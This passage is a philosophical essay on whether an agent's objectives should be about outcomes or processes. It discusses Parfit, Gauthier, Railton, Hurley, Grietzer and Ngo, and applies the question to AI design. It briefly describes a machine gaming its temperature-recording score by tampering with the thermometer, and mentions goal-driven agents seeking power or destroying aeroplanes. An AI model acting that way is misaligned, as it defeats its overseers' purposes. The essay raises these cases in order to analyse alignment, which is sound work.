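### When honesty leads to more honesty

Grietzer does not expect such conflicts to be common, because he thinks the rule suits only qualities that meet a "material efficacy condition". A practice like mathematics meets it if, in ordinary circumstances, the best mathematical acts are also roughly the most effective mathematical acts for producing more good mathematics later. A quality like kindness meets it if people almost always have some option that is both very kind and very effective at promoting kindness. An agent who follows the rule should then produce about as much total kindness as one who simply tries to maximize it.

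Mira's choice fails this test, because the honest answer leads to a total of 19 and the lie to 31. Suppose she could also bring up the retraction herself and explain how she has checked her stories ever since. If this act is rated 9 and leads to 25 later, its value tomorrow is 9 + 2.2 = 11.2, the highest of the three. Its total as seen today is 34, also the highest. Mira now wants the same thing on both days, so the condition removes the conflict that the rule alone leaves in place.

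The condition is empirical, and it is more plausible for some practices than for others. Grietzer supports it with an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that mathematics that is good in one way tends to lead to mathematics that is good in many other ways. Grietzer also admits exceptions, such as a billionaire offering mathematics $100 billion if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. That long division would be the most useful piece of mathematics, but not the best. The evidence is thinner for honesty. Honest people often earn trust, which gives them more chances to be honest, but a reporter who admits mistakes may also lose her job to one who doesn't.

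The second term also needs a total, and Grietzer doubts that such totals always make sense. Anyone trying to maximize philosophical excellence across the universe has to ask whether to fill it with copies of ancient Greek philosophy, and he thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher deciding what to write next only needs to compare a few ways her subject might develop. So g is usable in ordinary decisions but may be undefined in extraordinary ones. Grietzer accepts that expected utility could represent choices made this way, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. He also argues that such agents are unusually stable, which is a separate question from whether their preferences are consistent.

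### Whether a virtue can guide a search

Even if a virtue can rank acts, it may not help an agent find them. A chess program scores positions and searches for moves that lead to good ones, so it can find moves its programmers never thought of. According to one objection, a virtue such as loyalty is more like a finished list of moves, because it describes how a loyal friend acts but gives a machine nothing to guide a search. A programmer would have to write down what a loyal friend does when someone is ill, broke or in the wrong, and the work would grow with the number of situations.

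Virtue ethicists usually answer that virtue includes practical wisdom, which involves foreseeing the effects of one's acts. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a loyal friend may foresee the effects of ten different acts and still need a way to choose among them.

Wedgwood and Grietzer each supply a score for acts, and a machine can search for the act with the best score as easily as for the best chess move. The objection is stronger against the virtuous-agent standard, which offers only a virtuous person's example to copy. One could try to infer a score from what she chooses, but the score would reflect her mistakes. If a kind nurse never uses a certain treatment because she hasn't heard of it, the inferred score may count the treatment as unkind, and a machine that knows about the treatment would then avoid it. Asking what she would choose if she were fully informed avoids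 this error, but her actual choices don't reveal the answer.

Scoring acts rather than results can remove an incentive to cheat. Suppose a machine's task is to keep an honest record of patients' temperatures. If its score depends only on how closely the chart matches the thermometer, it can write down any number and then warm or cool the thermometer to match. Doing this would not raise its score if it were scored on whether it copied the reading.

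The difficulty is rating acts that nobody has thought of. Grietzer suggests starting with a learned model of honesty, probably based on a large language model, and using it to train an AI system. The trained system would then provide the basis for a new model of honesty, and the process would repeat. Human experts would have to judge each new model better than the last. But a search for the highest-rated act will also find acts that the model wrongly rates as honest, and a more powerful search will find more of them.

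## Whether the choice between outcomes and processes is arbitrary

Mira, the reporter, could judge her answer to the interviewers by its own honesty or by how much honesty it leads to. She can rank her possible answers consistently either way, so a sceptic may say that only taste can decide between the two standards. The argument has three premises:

1. The consistency conditions do not determine what an agent's preferences should be about.
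2. Reason cannot criticize what someone ultimately wants. It can only check whether her wants fit together and whether her plans will satisfy them.
3. Anyone who gives a reason for adopting an objective is applying a standard, and that standard is already an objective over outcomes or over processes.

If all three are true, every argument for either kind of objective begins by assuming one, and the choice seems arbitrary.

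The premise about consistency is correct. Outcome-based and process-based objectives can both satisfy the consistency conditions, just as both can satisfy Suzumura and Xu's shared axioms, and either kind can be redescribed as the other. Once an agent has settled what her preferences are about, the conditions rule out some behaviour under both kinds of objective, but they give no general reason to prefer outcomes.

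### Whether reason can criticize an end

Hume illustrated the second premise with an extreme example. In his view, a man who would rather let the whole world perish than get a scratch on his finger does not go against reason.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt just as much. Many people find this preference irrational even if it fits with everything else he wants. *Parfit's P* discusses the Critical Present-aim Theory, which Parfit favoured. On this theory, a person's reasons depend on her present aims, but some aims are open to rational criticism.

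If Parfit is right, Hume's premise is false, but that alone does little to settle the choice between outcomes and processes. A criticism that applies only to bizarre aims, such as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, doesn't apply to wanting to win or to wanting to win cleanly.

Hume's premise also does not show that the choice is arbitrary. A mother can't prove that she ought to love her own son more than the boy next door, but she would not toss a coin to decide between them. The premise implies that someone with no ends at all could not use reason to choose one, but nobody is in that position. People who wonder whether to care about process already care about many things, and an objective can fit those things well or badly. The premise also applies equally to outcomes, so if it prevents a runner from justifying her concern for how she wins, it prevents a spectator from justifying a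 concern for the medal alone.

### When a standard recommends a different objective

People who care about outcomes can find reasons to care about processes instead. This contradicts the third premise, which suggests that people who care about either one will always find reasons to go on caring about it. For example, a trader may want only to make as much money as possible. If customers know that she is honest, she earns 10 a week. If they know that she lies whenever lying pays, they check everything she says, and she earns 6. By her own standard, she should become honest, which means becoming someone who points out a hidden fault even when keeping quiet would make her more money.

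Resolving to be honest only when honesty is in one's interest would not be enough. Parfit describes a driver whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver there would take him home for a large reward, which he could pay only on arrival. The stranded driver cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Since paying would be worse for him once he was home, he knows he would not pay, and the other driver can tell. He spends the night in the desert, although someone disposed to keep promises even at a loss would have got a lift.

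The result depends on how well people can read one another. As Parfit points out, it may be best of all to seem trustworthy without being so. Suppose a liar whom nobody suspects earns 12, and the chance that customers see through her is p. She can then expect

6p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 6p

which is less than 10 only if p is more than one third. Below that, the trader's standard recommends lying.

Standards about process can likewise give people reason to attend to results. Suppose a fund manager promises to get a widow the best lawful return. If the manager values keeping promises for its own sake, that is a reason to become someone who thinks about little but returns at work. Kindness works similarly. In the discussion of his *Aligning to Virtues*, Richard Ngo remarks that someone who deeply loves another person will naturally try to achieve good outcomes for them.

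| Standard | Circumstances | Disposition it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible | Customers can tell who lies | Honesty, even when a lie would pay |
| Earn as much as possible | Customers cannot tell | Lying whenever it pays |
| Deal honestly | Customers may or may not be able to tell | Honesty, even when a lie would pay |
| Keep promises | She has promised a client the best lawful return | Attention to returns, within the law |
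| Be kind | A friend is ill | Concern for whether the friend recovers |

Process standards recommend actions only within limits. The fund manager may not forge her accounts, and a kind person will not help one friend by tormenting another. A bare ban on lying recommends even less. It would allow someone to take a pill that made her care only about results, since taking a pill is not lying, but it would give her no reason to take it.

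Common-sense duties can also give people reason to consider what they achieve together. Suppose two mothers can each give either her own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2. Each child gets 1 if both mothers put their own child first, but 2 if both help the other's child. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) proposes that in such cases people should do what would best achieve their moral aims if everyone did it. This is still not an impartial outcome objective, because each mother still aims at the good of her own child.

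So the third premise is true, since every standard is already an objective, but someone who judges by one standard may have good reason to adopt another. If customers can tell when a trader is lying, a trader who starts from profit and one who starts from honesty can both have good reason to be honest. The choice of disposition is then not arbitrary, although the traders still disagree about why honesty is worth having.

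If the lack of a neutral starting point made a choice arbitrary, the choice between trusting experiments and trusting horoscopes would be arbitrary too. Anyone making that choice has to use some standard of evidence, and any standard will already favour some ways of forming beliefs. Yet few people conclude that the choice is a matter of taste. The comparison is imperfect, because a failed prediction can count against an astrologer by her own standards, while a successful liar may never meet anything that counts against her by hers. But it does show that people can have reasons for a choice without having a neutral starting point.

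### Theories that recommend disbelief in themselves

Suppose the trader cannot stay honest while she believes that only profit matters, because the belief tempts her to lie whenever lying would be profitable. Judged by profit alone, she should then give up that belief. She might hire a hypnotist to change it, and the hypnotist would also have to make her forget the visit, since it is hard to keep a belief while remembering that one acquired it for the money. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should come to believe some other theory.

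He distinguishes this from a theory's failing in its own terms. His main example is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that her own life go as well as possible. Kate, a writer, finds her work rewarding because her strongest desire is for her books to be good. The same desire makes her work until she collapses and becomes depressed. If this desire were weaker, she would avoid the collapses, but her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. The theory is "indirectly self-defeating" for Kate because her life would go worse if she were disposed never to act against her own interests.

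Parfit denies that this refutes the theory. The theory gives Kate the aim of a good life, not the aim of being self-interested, and it implies that she should keep the desire that makes her life better. If a doctor advises a patient to move to a healthier climate and the patient stays and dies, the advice was not wrong. Parfit defends consequentialism in the same way. People who always tried to do the most good would seldom act on the loves and ambitions from which most happiness comes, so their disposition might make outcomes worse. A consequentialist can then recommend a different disposition.

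Parfit argues that the trader's figures can't be evidence that honesty matters in itself. If profit is all that matters, the belief that honesty matters in itself is false, however profitable it is. If profit is not all that matters, the recommendation to hold that belief comes from a mistaken theory, so it doesn't support the belief's truth.

In a grimmer example from Parfit, two people share an island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up, a threat he would carry out. The other frees himself by making himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. One day the man with the bomb forgets that the other has changed and demands a coconut under the same threat. The other refuses, and both die. According to Parfit, it was rational to acquire the belief, because it was almost certain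 to end the slavery, but irrational to refuse the coconut.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

David Gauthier thought that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for her, given what others do. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when breaking one would be better for her.

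Suppose two traders agree to warn each other about bad suppliers. If both keep the agreement, each earns 10, and if both break it, each earns 6. If only one breaks it, that trader earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each trader therefore earns 2 more by breaking it, whatever the other does. Two straightforward maximizers break the agreement and earn 6 each, while two constrained maximizers who recognize each other keep it and earn 10 each. Gauthier assumes only that people can recognize each other's dispositions, even if imperfectly, well enough for constrained maximizers to do better on average. He concludes that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer and rational to act as one.

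Parfit (2001) tried again to refute this argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, after failing to convince Gauthier earlier. According to Parfit, Gauthier concedes that acting morally may be worse for us, and that we may know this, but still holds that acting morally is rational.

Both philosophers can agree that constrained traders earn more and that a trader would earn more still by secretly breaking tonight's agreement. They disagree about whether the advantage of the disposition makes tonight's act rational. Under the standard "do what pays most", a trader should keep agreements if the standard applies to dispositions, but break this one if it applies to acts. Parfit applies the standard to each separately, and accepts that someone with the best disposition will sometimes act irrationally. His view is consistent, but it means that even a person who cares only about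 outcomes has to decide what she is evaluating, and the payoffs do not determine that choice.

### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

Someone might hope to get the benefits of honesty without changing her beliefs. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A coach tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He does, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and wins more. He hides nothing from himself, and he would have given up the plan if his play had got worse.

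Railton distinguishes two views that people often confuse. Subjective consequentialism is the view that one should always deliberate by trying to work out which act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism is only the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. A sophisticated consequentialist accepts the objective view and uses whatever ways of thinking lead her to act well. For example, a tightrope walker should not reflect on the value of concentrating, and a timid employee who knows that deliberating will make him lose his nerve should just ask for the raise.

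Railton's example from private life is Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. When a friend asks about needier people he could help, Juan says the world is better for having such marriages in it. He doesn't think about the good of the world when he makes her breakfast, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life morally indefensible, which Railton calls a counterfactual condition.

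The condition makes it harder to say what Juan's objective is, because he acts for his wife's sake but has made the arrangement subject to review. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the problem lies in this governing condition as well as in the consequentialist's motives, so changing the motives does not remove it. Railton had already argued that the condition need not spoil the marriage, and that people who never let anyone question their private lives cut themselves off from the rest of the world. *The Alienation Objection* describes another reply, that direct concern for a particular person is already part of caring about everyone.

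The trader faces the same problem. Suppose her customers learn that she reviews her honesty every January and will drop it if lying would pay more. They trust her a little less, and she earns 8. By her standard, honesty without the annual review is better, because it earns 10. But without the review, her concern for profit can no longer bring her back to lying.

Railton accepts this sort of result. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to convert to Kantianism and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton denies that this would make consequentialism false, since the conditions under which people should accept a theory differ from those under which it is true. He also holds that an act can come from the best available disposition and still be wrong. For example,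 someone who has trained herself to help at once in emergencies will occasionally do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented.

Some philosophers object that a moral theory must be one that people could always recognize and teach openly. Railton answers that this requirement begs the question because it exempts the teaching of a theory from assessment by its consequences. But anyone who insists on judging the teaching by its consequences is also making an assumption, so the sceptic's third premise describes this part of the debate well.

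### The case for putting outcomes first

A defender of outcomes may say the choice is not arbitrary because processes matter only for their results. For example, honest traders earn trust, and fair trials convict fewer innocent people. If these benefits explain why people value honesty and fairness, there seems to be no need to suppose that the processes are also valuable in themselves.

Hurley's *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* also sets out more abstract arguments for focusing on outcomes, before attacking them. It seems undeniable that it is always right to do what is best, and "best" seems to describe outcomes. Every act brings something about, so it is natural to think that every act aims at an outcome. Standard theories of mind also treat a desire as an attitude to a proposition. On that account, a woman who wants to tell the truth wants it to be the case that she tells the truth,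 and she acts to make it so.

Hurley argues that these arguments depend on two confusions. One concerns the phrase "bring about". If I tell you the truth out of respect, I bring it about that I tell you the truth out of respect, but this is trivially so for every successful act. It does not follow that I spoke in order to produce that event, or because the event was valuable. My reason may just have been that you deserve the truth.

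The other confusion is between the best act and the act with the best outcome. It is nearly a platitude that it is right to do the best act, and followers of Kant and Aristotle can accept it. The controversial claim that it is right to do whatever has the best outcome follows from this only if a ranking of outcomes can capture everything of value without distortion. The two sides disagree about whether it can.

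Hurley illustrates the distortion with tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them. On the face of it, the law gives victims a way to hold wrongdoers to account. Many legal theorists instead explain it by its social benefits, such as deterrence. On their view, courts call an act wrongful because doing so is useful, and the fact that one person wronged another plays no part in the explanation. Hurley thinks this leaves people who wanted to know what reasons they have looking instead for reasons it would be useful to believe in.

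Cummiskey (2026), reviewing the book in *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, finds Hurley's reply to consequentializing convincing but objects that Hurley assumes too much elsewhere. According to Cummiskey, Hurley takes it as obvious that consequentialism is unacceptable, and so thinks nothing is left to discuss once its abstract supports are gone. He replies that many consequentialists do not rely on those supports, but examine particular reasons for thinking that a duty should override good results and find them inadequate.

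Cummiskey adds that Hurley treats consequentialism as a way of making decisions, although its defenders since Mill have offered it as an account of what makes acts right. Philip Pettit, for instance, thinks that consequentialists should encourage people to act from honesty, respect and friendship. Hurley answers that Pettit gives people the wrong kind of reason for doing so. Cummiskey replies that this begs the question, because if consequentialism is true, its opponents are the ones who lack good reasons of the right kind.

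Hurley's distinctions defeat the claim that anyone who acts at all must have an outcome objective, so outcomes are no longer the default. But the distinctions don't show that processes matter for their own sake or should be the default instead, and Hurley concedes that the failure of an argument for consequentialism does not refute the theory.

In an essay in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer objects to the remaining, more ordinary view that honesty's usefulness explains why people value it. Grietzer argues that people do not reason this way about things they care about. Defenders of quantum physics research, for example, often mention the technology it has led to, but they don't mean that the technology is all the research is worth. Grietzer sees the applications as evidence that the research belongs to a flourishing whole. A consequentialist would see the same facts as a sign that someone had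 counted the technology's value twice.

Both readings predict that people will value useful things, so finding that they do doesn't favor either reading. A better test is to hold the results fixed and vary the process. Railton suggests comparing two lives that are alike in all but one respect, and asking which one rational, informed and experienced people would prefer. For example, two athletes might have the same medals, the same pleasures and the same effect on everyone else, except that one of them doped and nobody will ever know. If well-informed people consistently prefer the career without doping, that is some evidence that it matters how an athlete wins.

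A defender of outcomes can say that intuitions against cheating come from a world in which cheats usually do harm, and persist even where there is no harm. Railton also admits that nobody is fully informed, so in practice we listen to people we think are better informed. The test is therefore not neutral, but it is more than an appeal to taste, because someone's preference may change once she imagines the two lives in detail.

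### Stability under learning and selection

Grietzer offers a different reason to adopt objectives such as honesty. Learners repeat what works, and other people copy it. Someone who promotes honesty by honest means therefore strengthens the habit she values each time she succeeds. If she used any available means, her successes would strengthen whatever behavior worked, which may be dishonest.

Grietzer's example is a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy by killing its enemies. If the government pays the police more whenever they report finding an enemy, the police grow, and they may end up controlling the effort they were supposed to serve. Similarly, a part of a single mind or machine that was useful for reaching a goal could gradually take over. Grietzer thinks that objectives of the form "promote x x-ingly" resist this because the same standard applies to every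 part of the agent. For example, if an agent's objective is to promote honesty honestly, its parts have to be honest too.

The argument is plausible, but Grietzer supports it with examples rather than experiments. A reader of the version published as *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue* agreed that how people pursue something can be part of its value, but was not convinced that this form of agency is natural for AI systems.

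Stability is also a poor guide to what is worth valuing. A feud between two families is very stable because each act of revenge gives the other side a reason for the next. The families promote revenge vengefully. Grietzer can reply that a genuine practice must also go along with many smaller things that people already value, as good mathematics goes along with elegant proofs and clear exposition. This reply excludes the feud, but it depends heavily on those smaller goods, and someone still has to explain why they are good.

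Whether an objective lasts is an outcome, so this ground relies on results more openly than its name suggests. Grietzer allows that someone who wanted as much democracy as possible might decide, for consequentialist reasons, to promote it only democratically. This reliance on results is no objection for a person who already values honest conduct, because Grietzer's decision rule gives some weight to her own later honesty. But stability gives someone who has not yet chosen a reason to favour honesty only if she wants her choice to last. Most people probably do want that, but someone defending a process standard does not have to explain why.

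### Cooperation and agreement

In *Aligning to Virtues*, Ngo starts from the problem of living with others who want different things. An agent with goals for the world has a reason to gain power over it, which brings it into conflict with everyone who has other goals, distrusts its motives or disagrees with its methods. Ngo sees virtues as traits that let agents work together and encourage the same traits in one another. Honest agents can trust each other, for example, and their trust rewards honesty. Ngo also claims that people agree more about virtues than about results. Voters who disagree about whether a politician has done any good may still agree about whether she is honest.

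One reader objected that the agreement is only in words. Almost everyone admires duty and honour, but duty may be to a good cause or a terrible one, and people have killed for honour. Another reader suspected that today's agreement depends on circumstances. People need one another's labour and goodwill, so they can't stray far from shared norms. Much of that pressure might disappear if advanced AI made individuals self-sufficient.

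A third objection was that a virtuous AI system that plays fair may lose to a competitor that does whatever it takes. The same reader would rather have an aviation authority run by someone who coldly calculates consequences than by an official of great integrity who doesn't think hard about crashes. Someone answered that a powerful enough agent of that kind, with the goal of preventing crashes, would destroy all the aeroplanes. Both descriptions are caricatures, as the participants partly acknowledged. An honest official would surely read the accident reports, and a sensible consequentialist would want people to be able to fly.

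The objection most relevant to arbitrariness was about where the virtues would come from. In the past, cultures developed them over centuries. If people now choose virtues by working out which ones would have the best results, the choice is still based on outcomes. Ngo proposed combining several methods: deferring to the processes that produced existing virtues, letting different people try different ones, comparing the properties of new virtues with properties people already value, and considering consequences. This is sensible, but it makes outcomes part of the standard for choosing virtues.

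Most of Ngo's case does concern results, since conflict is bad mainly because of what it does to people. But agreement can also matter as part of the process. If several people have to live under one standard, choosing one they can all accept treats each of them as having a say, whether or not it prevents a fight. An employee wants her manager to ask her about the new rota for the same kind of reason. This will not persuade someone who thinks having a say matters only when it improves the decision.

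### Simplicity

Consequentialists sometimes argue that their view needs only one kind of value, the goodness of outcomes, while other views need a long list of duties, rights and virtues. A similar argument says that if beliefs are attitudes to propositions, it is simpler to treat desires the same way. Hurley offers an equally simple contrast, on which truth guides beliefs and the good guides desires. Good things include acts, objects and traits as well as outcomes, so an account of desire can be simple without treating every desire as a desire for an outcome.

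An objective is not better for being short. "Earn as much as possible" and "never lie" are both short, but so is "own as many buttons as possible". Simplicity counts for more in a theory that explains why certain objectives are right, but such a theory has to assume that some objectives are right, which a follower of Hume denies. Parfit also says that we cannot assume the truth is simple, though he thinks it natural to hope that the best theory of rationality would recommend belief in itself, because the alternative is depressingly convoluted.

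People who prefer a simple objective because it is easier to teach, follow or check are appealing to outcomes. But someone can also prefer it because they treat simplicity as a sign of truth, which is a standard for beliefs and favors neither outcomes nor processes as such. Even then, simplicity is too weak a reason to decide much here, because there are simple accounts based on outcomes and simple accounts based on processes.

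### Choosing for someone else

People who choose an objective for themselves still have their reasons for choosing it, and those reasons can interfere with following it. The trader needed a hypnotist because her belief in profit kept getting in the way of her honesty. A shop owner who hires a manager avoids this problem. She can want only money, know that honest managers bring in more of it, and hire one who would never lie for profit. Neither of them has to forget anything, because the standard of profit and the disposition to be honest belong to different people.

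Designers of AI systems are in the owner's position. A company that cares about outcomes may have good reason to build a system with honesty as an objective. Conversely, one reader of *Aligning to Virtues* pointed out that a virtue ethicist would want to do what a virtuous person would do, which may not be to build a virtuous machine. A loyal and compassionate designer might decide that the best way to look after people is to build a system that maximizes their happiness, perhaps with some strict rules.

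Ngo concedes that virtues leave a system more room for judgment, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. Another reader argued that anyone who could reliably instil virtues could probably instil concern for human values directly, without using virtues as a substitute. That may be so, but a designer who is unsure of her methods has to compare what each objective would lead to if the system learned it imperfectly.

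The designer is also choosing for the people who will have to live with the system. If the trader picks the wrong objective for herself, she loses some customers, but the designer's choice affects how a machine will treat millions of strangers. Her private taste is a poor reason for that choice, so she owes them reasons they could accept, even if Hume was right that she could not prove those reasons to someone who cared about nothing.
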